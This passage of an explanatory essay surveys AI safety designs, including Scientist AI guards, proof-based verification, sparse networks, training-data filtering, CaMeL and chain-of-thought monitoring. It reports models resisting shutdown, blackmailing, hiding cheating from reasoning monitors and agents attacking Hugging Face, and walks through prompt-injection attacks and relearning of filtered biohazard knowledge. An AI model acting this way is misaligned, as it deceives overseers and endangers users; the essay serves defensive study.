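Even a correct safety cost must be weighted against the task cost. If an obstacle raised the long route's task cost from 4 to 9, the robot carrying the soup would go past the child, because that route would cost only 7. The developer could multiply the safety cost by a thousand, but then the robot might not enter any room with a person in it.

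LeCun's guardrails also conflict with his wish for the leading models to be open source and their guardrails to be shared. The guardrails are "immutable" in that the AI cannot change them through learning, but anyone who has the code can delete them. LeCun expects the "Good Guys' AI police" to defeat anyone who does. Public safety would then depend on the police having better AI than the criminals rather than on the design of the AI.

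### Plans that exploit a faulty prediction

Suppose that the safety cost is right but the world model predicts that the soup will stay farther from the child than it will. The predicted safety cost is then 1 instead of 5, so the short route scores 3 and the robot takes it. An occasional error like this would be unsurprising, but the larger worry is that planning favors such errors. The planner searches for the plan with the best predicted score, and it cannot distinguish a plan that is excellent from one that scores well only because the world model is wrong.

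Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CriticJEPA* with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Their planner improved each plan step by step, and they then carried out the plans to measure the true error, meaning how far the robot ended up from its target. Ten steps of improvement reduced the true error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it had risen to 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling, and the gap between the two had nearly doubled. When the world model was used to choose among eight heavily optimised plans, it picked the best one 12% of the time, no better than chance.

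They addressed this by searching less. They trained a generator on recorded journeys, used it to produce 100 plans, and used the world model only to choose among them. The true error fell to 20.2, lower than any amount of searching had achieved. The world model was fairly good at evaluating ordinary plans but poor at evaluating plans that the planner had optimised to score well.

The experiment measured distance to a target, not safety, but a planner should be able to exploit a predicted safety cost in the same way. The remedy works by keeping the planner close to what it has seen before, which is acceptable for a robot in a maze. But people want advanced AI partly for plans that nobody has thought of, and a world model is least reliable on those plans.

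Engineers can also add a margin for error. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, did this for simulated vehicles that park by camera. They point out that adding penalties to a planner's score does not guarantee that it will respect a limit, so their system checks each plan separately:

1. It translates the world model's predictions into physical positions and angles, and marks the obstacles in the current camera image.
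2. It takes its margin of error from earlier drives that played no part in training. With 99 such drives and a target of 95%, the margin would be the 95th smallest of the drives' worst errors.
3. It draws this margin around the planned path and keeps the plan only as far as every position inside the margin is safe and the vehicle could still stop safely.
4. It repeats the check on the final plan. The planner averages several good plans, and the average of passing a post on the left and passing it on the right is driving into it.

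In parking runs with a tractor and trailer, the share of unsafe runs fell from 34.4% without the shield to zero with it, and the share of successful runs rose from 60.4% to 82.3%. In this case, the safer system also parked better. The full system had no violations in 288 trials across three kinds of parking task, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1%.

The guarantee holds only if the obstacles stay still, the vehicle starts from a position where it can stop safely, and the new drive resembles the ones used to set the margin. The last condition is the hardest to meet. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee does not cover every plan that the planner considers, so it holds for the chosen plan only if that plan is typical too. A planner that picks the best of many candidates may well choose an atypical one.

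In 2024, LeCun listed planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes that a system compare its predictions with what it observes as it acts, and become more cautious when the two differ. This helps when errors build up gradually, but the added caution comes too late if the first serious error is fatal.

Accurate predictions would not be enough either. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a planner can meet a limit on average harm while allowing a few very severe accidents. A planner that minimises average harm would choose a plan with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing 500 units of harm, an average of 0.5, over a plan that is certain to do 1 unit. Someone has to decide whether average harm is the right thing to minimise.

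### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio would avoid some of these problems by building a system that does not pursue goals in the world. In Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), a record of a panel at Davos that January, he says that current models can acquire goals nobody chose, and that in tests some have resisted being shut down or resorted to blackmail. He blames their training, in which a language model first learns to imitate people, who have goals and sometimes lie, and then learns to produce answers that earn rewards.

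Bengio's Scientist AI would instead imitate an ideal science. The laws of physics give the same prediction whoever benefits from it, and Bengio says developers can define a training objective that pushes a neural network towards predictions of this kind. The network could have the same architecture as today's models, but the training objective and the preparation of the data would change. For example, the system would treat a sentence on the internet as evidence that somebody wrote it, not necessarily that it is true.

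In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors published a plan for an AI system with two main parts, neither of which takes actions. One generates theories that could explain the available evidence, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

### Sampling explanations instead of choosing one

Usually there are far too many possible theories to list. Bengio's group has worked on this problem since 2021 with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which are among the designs that Carvão recommended. A GFlowNet builds an explanation step by step and learns to produce each complete explanation x with a probability proportional to its score:

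P(x) = R(x) / Z

Here R(x) is the score and Z is the sum of all the scores. If three explanations score 6, 3 and 1, the network should produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A system trained to maximise the score would always produce the first one.

The name comes from a comparison with water in branching pipes. Ten units enter at the top, and at each junction as much flows out as flows in. Training adjusts the flows until 6, 3 and 1 units come out at the three ends. The network can then generate an explanation by following the pipes, choosing each branch with probability proportional to its flow, without first comparing all the explanations. If the score is a theory's initial plausibility multiplied by how well it predicts the evidence, the network samples theories in proportion to their probability given that evidence.

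This matters for safety because a dangerous possibility is often not the most likely one. But the network can give an explanation the right share only if it finds that explanation during training. If it never follows the branch that leads to the third explanation, it will behave as though that explanation did not exist.

### Vetoing an agent's actions

Bengio's most practical suggestion is to use the Scientist AI as a guard. An ordinary agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause a particular kind of harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability is too high.

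Suppose the predictor has two theories of how a chemical process works. The first has a probability of 0.9 and implies a 0.001 chance of an explosion. The second has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 0.2 chance. The averaged risk is:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

This is about 2.1%, so a limit of 1% blocks the action. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have put the risk at 0.1% and let the agent go ahead.

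The result depends heavily on the probability of the second theory. If it were 0.04 instead of 0.1, the average would be just under 0.9% and the guard would allow the action. In a 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues considered a more cautious rule, which bases the decision on a reasonably plausible theory that predicts a lot of harm. This rule would still block the action if the predictor treated a theory with a probability of 0.04 as plausible enough. It would also block many harmless actions, since people can nearly always think of a theory in which something goes wrong.

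A limit on the risk of each action can also mislead, because small risks add up. If an agent takes 1,000 actions that each carry an independent 0.9% risk of harm, all of them pass a 1% limit, but the chance that none causes harm is about 1 in 8,000. So the guard has to assess whole projects or use a much lower limit. When the moderator at Davos asked Bengio where the threshold should be, he answered that society has to decide, as it does for nuclear plants, rather than leaving the decision to the AI.

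A predictor without goals is easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask which action is most likely to make a company rich, carry out the answer and repeat. The design does nothing to stop a determined user or a careless company from doing this. Bengio argues that an honest predictor is still useful because it can act as a guardrail for the agents that companies are already building. It would then be a better monitor, but as with other monitors, an agent or a programmer may be able to switch it off.

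A more difficult objection is that developers cannot fully verify the predictor's honesty. They can check its forecasts about events that have happened, but they can test its estimate of whether a new action will cause a disaster only by allowing the action. Bengio would answer that the guarantee comes from the training objective, not from testing. But that guarantee assumes training succeeds completely, and real training never does. An agent could therefore find and exploit actions that the guard wrongly rates as safe, much as Liu and colleagues' planner exploited its world model. A guard trained separately from the agent, on different data, should be harder to exploit.

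Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system, with about $30 million from donors, roughly a thirtieth of what AMI has raised. The public evidence for Scientist AI is still mostly theory and small experiments. Researchers have used GFlowNets to propose varied candidates for new molecules and to make language models sample different lines of reasoning, but neither result shows that a predictor can recognise a dangerous plan. A more convincing test would be to have a predictor supervise an agent as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face, and count the attacks it missed and the useful work it blocked.

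### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors including Bengio and Stuart Russell, sets out the most ambitious of the three proposals. It requires a world model, a safety specification that says which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification as long as the world model is right. At best the certificate is a mathematical proof, but it may instead put an upper limit on the probability of harm. Kim and colleagues' parking system is a small example of the second kind.

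One example is a controller for a large battery. In the world model, charging raises the temperature by at most 2°C a minute, and the battery stops warming once charging ends. The specification requires that the temperature never exceed 60°C. The controller checks the temperature every minute and stops charging if it has reached 57°C. At the last check before charging stops, the battery is below 57°C, so it is below 59°C when charging stops a minute later, and the controller meets the specification.

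A computer can check that argument equally well whether a person, a trusted program or a deceptive AI wrote it, which is a large advantage over testing. Such checks would also help outsiders, who have had to trust METR's judgement about evidence that Anthropic redacted. A regulator could run the checker itself if the company let it see the world model and the specification.

The proof does not show whether the battery really behaves this way. If a cooling fan fails and the temperature rises by 5°C a minute, the battery can go from 56.9°C to 61.9°C before the controller reacts, even though every step of the proof is correct.

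### Whether proofs are still the obstacle

The objection that nobody would ever write the proofs was reasonable in 2024, but it is much weaker now. Proving even a modest program correct used to take experts years. In 2026, teams of AI agents produced computer-checked versions of some of the longest proofs in mathematics within weeks.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million and with Dalrymple as its director. The plan was to build tools for writing world models and specifications, train specialised AI to use them, and test the results in areas such as electricity grids. In late 2025 the agency dropped its plan to spend £18 million on a new organisation for the specialised AI, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they seemed likely to do much of that work. The programme shifted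 towards the tools. This was a sensible decision, but better mathematics alone won't solve the problems that remain.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that failures will occur in those parts. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, programs that run across several computers, whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, all in the specifications, the verification tools and the code connecting the programs to the outside world, where the developers had made false assumptions about how networks and files behave. They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

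Software is an easy case because people designed the computers it runs on. Critics of guaranteed safety argue that nobody can write a comparable model of biology or human society. To prove that a new DNA sequence will harm no one, for example, a verifier would need a model of how it might affect any human body. Supporters reply that a world model can be crude if it is cautious. A laboratory machine could refuse every sequence that is not on a list of harmless ones, and proving that it does so requires no theory of biology. But this machine could not make a new medicine until somebody had added it to the list.

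AI could write the world models and specifications as well as the proofs, and might do this better than people, who overlook things. But a checker can confirm only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. If an AI left the possibility of a cooling fan failing out of the battery's world model, by mistake or on purpose, the proof would still pass. Developers can test a world model against measurements and have several teams write competing versions, which should catch many errors in physical systems. A specification can't be tested against measurements, so people have to read it and decide whether it describes what they want, which will be hard if it is thousands of pages long.

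Longer proofs may also not be enough to verify a large language model. The battery proof concerns a simple controller with a rule that anyone can read. A proof about everything a large language model might do would have to deal with billions of weights, and the statement to be proved may be false, since testers keep finding prompts that make these models misbehave. Dalrymple's approach can avoid this problem by leaving the language model unverified and checking only what it produces, such as a controller or a schedule for a power station. That works when the product is small and has a clear purpose, but an agent with internet access produces emails, code and purchases, and nobody has a specification for those.

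The approach therefore looks most promising for power grids, medical devices and other engineered systems, where specialists already write models and safety limits. It could also help with security, for instance by proving that a sandbox lets data out only through approved channels. Such a proof might have exposed the shared service through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet, if the people writing the world model had included that service.

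## Designs that can be inspected, limited or confined

LeCun, Bengio and Dalrymple want to replace today's language models or put a new kind of system in charge of them. Other researchers keep the neural network and most of the usual training methods but change one thing about how developers build the system. Some try to make the network simple enough for people to inspect, as Carvão hoped leaner models would be. Others keep dangerous facts out of the model, or separate the part of an agent that reads strangers' messages from the part that decides what to do.

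### Networks small enough to read

Ramin Hasani, Daniela Rus and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed liquid neural networks, one of Carvão's examples. Their inspiration was a worm, *C. elegans*, that finds food and avoids danger with only 302 neurons. Each neuron in a liquid network has a state, x, that changes continuously, and the input, I, affects how fast it changes:

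dx/dt = −(1/τ + f(x, I)) × x + f(x, I) × A

Training sets the constants τ and A and the function f. The neuron's response time is τ / (1 + τf). If τ is one second and f is 0, the neuron takes about a second to cover most of the distance to a new level. If the input raises f to 4, it takes a fifth of a second. The same neuron can react slowly on a straight road and quickly at a bend, so a network may need fewer neurons.

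In Digital Watch's *The State of the model* (2025), a record of a talk, Rus says that 19 liquid neurons can do better than tens of thousands of conventional ones, and that people can understand how they reach a decision. This slightly overstates the design's advantages. In the driving system that Rus and her colleagues published in 2020, the 19 neurons did the steering, but a conventional network first reduced the camera image to 32 features. An engineer could trace how those features determined the steering, but would find it harder to tell why the vision network had mistaken a shadow for the edge of the road.

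This readability has not carried over to language models. Hasani and Rus helped found Liquid AI, whose 2025 LFM2 models combine short-range filters with the attention mechanism used in ordinary language models. The models are efficient enough to run on a phone, but they have hundreds of millions of weights or more, and nobody can read them as an engineer might read a network of 19 neurons.

In an ordinary language model, a neuron connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. About one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

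They then searched for circuits, the smallest sets of parts that can still do a given task. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit they found, one neuron detects quotation marks and another records whether the mark is single or double. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, copies the type of mark to the end of the quoted text. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. The model could still do the task with everything else disabled, and did badly when the researchers disabled only the circuit. Across 20 such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

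Reading a circuit also let the researchers predict a mistake. The model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average. Long lists did make the model output the wrong closing bracket, and they caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At that rate, the sparse equivalent of a $100 million training run would cost at least $10 billion. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two, and perhaps studying only a narrow subject such as deception. In early tests, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation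 mark had been used and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became more likely to choose the other mark.

Even the sparse models remain mostly unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, switched off one weight at a time, had a language model describe the passages where this made a difference, and checked the description on new text. About 15% of the surviving weights they sampled from OpenAI's model passed the strictest check, compared with 0.4% in an ordinary model. That is a big improvement, but about 85% still lack a reliable description. An inspector can learn from a passing description when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

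### Named concepts and explicit logic

Developers can also make a model base its decisions on concepts that people have named. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues did this for knee X-rays. One network estimated features that a radiologist would recognise, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and another graded the arthritis from those estimates alone. A doctor who disagreed about a bone spur could correct that estimate and get a new grade. These "concept bottleneck" models were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

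The concept names can mislead, though. Later researchers found that a network can encode extra information in the exact values of its estimates, so a score of 0.73 for "bone spur" may also carry unrelated information about the scan. A general assistant also needs far more concepts than anyone can list. In February 2026 the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights that passes its internal signals through tens of thousands of named concepts. It also has concepts that emerged in training, and a remainder with no label. If the model were deceptive, the unlabelled remainder would be a likely place to find the deception.

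Neural-symbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. *AI beyond ChatGPT* (Garcez, 2025) describes a cycle in which developers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason about them formally, and build the corrected rules back in before training continues. In one example, researchers extracted rules from a network that predicts which online gamblers are at risk of harm and checked them for indirect gender bias. If a rule treated men and women differently for no good reason, they could train the network to stop using it.

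This helps only as far as the rules describe the network accurately. If they match its decisions for 98% of 100,000 gamblers, an auditor who reads only the rules will be wrong about how the network treats the other 2,000. Garcez argues that the approach could make AI fair, safe and efficient, but offers no measurements from a large language model to support this.

Logic gives a stronger guarantee when it determines the final answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, used a language model to suggest extra points and lines for a geometry problem, and a logic program to derive the proof. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. A bad suggestion could waste time but could not produce a false proof. But like Dalrymple's proposal, this design works only for tasks with a reliable checker.

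Understanding one part of a model does not make the whole model predictable. The main components of OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Someone who understands those nine knows how the model closes a quotation, but not what the other 32 do in other kinds of text. Dangerous behavior may depend on parts that matter only in rare situations, so inspection, like testing, is better at finding faults than at ruling them out.

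### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Filters added after training are useless once somebody downloads a model and runs it without them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the dangerous knowledge a model learns by filtering its training data. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms associated with biological threats. The strictest version of the filter removed all of these, about 8% of the documents used in pretraining. A gentler version used a small model to check some of them and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

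The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general knowledge and reasoning. On questions about biology relevant to weapons, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options.

To test whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, the researchers retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards, which suppress knowledge after training, usually fail within a few hundred. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles restored suppressed knowledge but not filtered knowledge.

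The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip per hour, so the price of computing power would not stop anyone. O'Brien and colleagues think the need for good training material might stop attackers, because the makers of the biology, chemistry and hacking tests they drew on had spent over $200,000 on data and questions. A lone amateur would struggle to pay that much, but a government could easily do so.

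An easier attack is to give the model the missing facts. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. An agent with a web browser could find the abstract itself. A safeguard that disrupts the model's handling of dangerous biology blocked this attack, but none of the defenses the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

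Filtering also works against only some dangers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for general dispositions such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. Hacking ability is also hard to filter out, because much of the necessary knowledge is ordinary programming knowledge. No filter could have made OpenAI's agents incapable of attacking Hugging Face without also making them poor programmers.

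### Finer filters and removable parts

Removing whole documents from training data wastes useful text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless articles. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the равnivalent figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, and the researchers saw no noticeable loss on exam questions in other subjects.

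That figure of 7,000 does not measure how much harder an attacker has to work. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much medical text a model with about a billion weights had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. It took 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. Their own method runs a training step in reverse on medical documents once every 50 steps during pretraining, which makes the model worse at predicting them. Attackers then needed 2.09 million tokens, over 20 times as many as after document filtering, but still only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. The model also lost slightly more of its knowledge of biology than a filtered one did.

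Another approach lets the model learn dangerous material but confines it to a part that developers can delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a few neurons and attention heads for this material. Documents labelled as dangerous could change only the reserved part. The researchers switched that part off when training on documents labelled as safe, so that the model learned to work without it. Uncertain documents could change any part of the model. After training, the researchers deleted the reserved part by setting its weights to zero.

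The main advantage is that labelling mistakes do less damage. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, dangerous documents that nobody labelled also tend to change that part more than the rest. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. A developer could also keep the complete version for approved laboratories, which would help vaccine researchers who may need the same facts as a terrorist.

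| Method | Largest model | Retraining needed to restore the knowledge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion weights | More than about 300 million tokens | Under 1% of training computation |
| Removable part (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million weights | 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after ordinary unlearning | Training 6% slower |
| Reversed training steps (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion weights | 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering | Some loss of biology |

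These numbers can't be used to rank the methods, because each group removed different knowledge and tested recovery differently. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, for example, recovery also took 92 million tokens after strict filtering, so deleting the removable part did not make the knowledge any harder to restore than filtering did.

It is unclear whether any of this works on a frontier model. The trend with model size is encouraging, but a much more capable model might infer the missing facts from the general biology it was allowed to learn, and a model with 6.9 billion weights is a poor test of that. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

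### CaMeL and the untrusted email

An agent that reads email receives the user's request and the text of the messages in one stream, and no method reliably makes a model follow the request while ignoring instructions in the messages. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which they hide an instruction in an email or a web page for the agent to carry out.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, turns this into a full system. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

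1. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the reading model extract an address, and sends the reminder there.
2. A separate piece of ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The reading model looks for the address. It has no tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.
4. The interpreter notes that the address came from an email, which makes it untrusted.
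5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a rule that reminders may go only to trusted recipients. If it doesn't recognise the address, it asks the user.

If the email contains a hidden order to forward the whole inbox to a thief, nothing happens, because the program has no forwarding step and the planning model never receives the order. A subtler attacker might write that Bob's address has changed. The reading model may then return the thief's address, which would have defeated Willison's original design. CaMeL catches this at the last step. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, the interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it.

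Google DeepMind reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel jobs, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured attacks on teams of agents doing similar jobs. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded against unprotected teams, compared with 0.2% when every agent used CaMeL. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even when unprotected, although the researchers warn that attackers who adapt to the model would probably do better.

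The remaining 0.2% came from the way agents passed information to each other. In one demonstration, a user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague named Julie, but the applicant database contained a planted request to email the data to an outsider. The request never reached the coordinating agent's planner. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary, which carried the request, into the instructions for a messaging agent. That agent trusted all input from the coordinator, so it emailed the outsider as well. Peters-Gill and colleagues then made agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, after which no attack succeeded.

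### What confinement costs, and what it leaves open

The planner has to write its program before it has seen the data, so it can't adjust the program to what the data contains. On a set of industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL cut the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, though by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival system, reports a much worse result, with CaMeL stopping all 629 attacks but completing just 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). That comparison was not independent and required adapting CaMeL, but the gap between 30% and 77% suggests that the loss in completed tasks depends heavily on the model and the setup.

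Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to confine. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for everything that might appear, which took about 40 branches per plan instead of four. The resulting system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models and remained open to an attack in which a web page steers the agent down a branch already in the plan. For example, if the plan contains a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can get the agent to click it. A rule about trusted recipients doesn't prevent this, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

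Users also have to write the rules and approve the exceptions. Willison worries that people who see too many approval requests will agree to all of them. He still prefers CaMeL to filters that detect attacks, since an attacker will look for whatever the filter misses, and "99% is a failing grade" in security. The design's strength is that its protection comes from ordinary software rather than from a model's judgement.

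That protection depends on the planner itself being trustworthy. No outsider gave OpenAI's agents the idea of attacking Hugging Face, so separating instructions from data would not have removed their motive. A fixed plan might still have helped, because a monitor could have read it before anything ran. But an agent looking for software flaws has to react to what it finds, so it would do the job badly if it had to commit to a plan in advance.

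### Reasoning that nobody can read

Today's language models do much of their reasoning in text that monitors can read, although nobody designed this feature for safety. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and dozens of colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations called this a fragile opportunity. They asked developers to measure how well monitors can use the reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and design new models.

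A few months earlier, OpenAI had found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating on programming tasks, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when the researchers penalised the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete without such a penalty. When Anthropic added hints to test questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in only about a quarter of the cases where it used them.

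A change of architecture could remove the written reasoning. Normally a model condenses thousands of internal numbers into a single token before it continues. In December 2024, researchers at Meta published Coconut, a method that feeds those numbers straight back into the model. On a test of logical planning, a small model scored 97% with this method and 77.5% when it reasoned in words, and it needed fewer steps. On school mathematics it did worse, scoring 34% instead of 43%. If later versions did better on all kinds of tasks, the most efficient design would also be the hardest to supervise.

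In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations of how well monitors can read a model's reasoning. Monitors usually did better when they could see the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. At the scale OpenAI examined, reinforcement learning had not made the reasoning noticeably less useful to monitors. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation.

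METR relied partly on such reasoning to establish why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which would have been much harder to tell from their actions alone. A company that switched to hidden reasoning would lose much of that evidence in exchange for a model that was faster and cheaper to run.

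## Whether companies adopt costly safeguards unasked

Few current laws would stop a company from switching to hidden reasoning. Filters, sandboxes and cleaner training data also help only if developers use them, and most require money or time. A developer racing a rival may skip a safeguard it believes in because it expects the rival to skip it.

### A race between careful and reckless developers

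*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a simple model of this worry, in which two teams race to be the first to dominate a market with AI. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions, which cost money and keep its speed at 1, or ignores them and moves at a higher speed, s. Both teams earn a little along the way, but the first to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that always ignores precautions has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

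Suppose that the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, and that a reckless team is 1.5 times as fast. If the prize is worth 100 per round to a careful winner, it is worth 150 per round to a reckless one, who gets it in two thirds of the time. With a 50% risk of disaster, a team can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 50 | 0 |
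| Reckless team | 75 | 37.5 |

Each team would get 50 if both were careful and 37.5 if both were reckless. But each team gets more by being reckless, whatever its rival does.

Caution by everyone beats recklessness by everyone when s × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means:

p > 1 − 1/s

Han and colleagues also assume that teams copy whichever strategy earns more. Caution then tends to spread when the payoffs in its row add up to more than those in the reckless row, which requires a higher risk:

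p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, both teams gain from taking the risk. Above 78%, fear of losing everything keeps them careful. Between the two, both teams would do better if they were careful, but they end up reckless. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because one reckless team is enough to take the prize from the other four.

Nobody has measured s or p for real AI companies, and the results depend heavily on some of the assumptions. The most important is that the only harm from a disaster is the loss of the teams' own winnings. If a disaster also did the public ten times as much damage as the prize is worth, the lower threshold would fall from 33% to about 3%. The upper threshold would stay the same because the teams would not bear that damage. Rules would then be needed at almost any serious level of risk.

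In the model, the winner also takes the whole prize, however narrow its lead. Even if precautions slowed a team by only 1%, skipping them would be the winning strategy at risks between about 1% and 67%. The model is therefore too pessimistic about safeguards that cause little delay, since a real company that releases an AI system three days late does not lose all its customers. Han and colleagues find that caution does much better when the finish is far away and teams depend mainly on current earnings, and that the chance of getting caught then matters more than speed.

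### What penalties and promises change

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), the same group modeled careful teams that could slow down reckless ones, for example by reporting their misconduct or refusing to share research with them. Punishing a rival also slows the punishing team. If the penalty stops the reckless team completely, a careful team that punishes does better than a reckless one across the whole range from 33% to 78%, even if both stop. A weaker penalty works in only part of that range.

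This suggests that a power to suspend an AI model would change companies' behaviour much more than California's maximum fine of $1 million, which would hardly slow a large developer. But a powerful penalty that is easy to impose also suppresses risk-taking when the risk is below 33%, even though such risk-taking is beneficial in the model. Rewarding careful teams avoids this problem but usually discourages recklessness less.

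Binding promises can provide the benefits of penalties without punishing everyone who takes a risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models two teams that can agree in advance to be careful, with the agreement taking effect only if both accept. If one cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A team that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but its rival will take risks too. Han and colleagues found that these agreements reduced recklessness at intermediate levels of risk and left teams free to innovate when the risk was low. When penalties were less effective, some teams signed and cheated.

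A promise to be careful only as long as a rival is careful does not achieve the same result. In the original model, some teams start carefully and then copy their rival's previous move. These teams do not widen the range in which caution wins, because a reckless rival has taken the lead by the time they react.

### Amodei's race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks companies can also compete to be safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic encourages this when it recruits. If a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and accepts that the commercial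 race to the bottom is also real.

There is some evidence that companies adopt safeguards unasked. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. OpenAI also brought in embedded evaluators within weeks of Anthropic's announcement that it had done so. But job candidates who favor safer companies can reward only the safeguards they can see, such as a published policy. They may not learn that a test environment is badly isolated until agents escape from it.

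Amodei acknowledges that the strategy also has a drawback. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, so Anthropic has a reason to stay ahead, and a company that stays ahead speeds up the whole field.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic likens embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Karpf replies that the government requires bank examiners and can impose heavy fines. Without such legal backing, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also asks who will pay the evaluators, since one who earns a fifth as much as the company's staff will eventually apply to join them.

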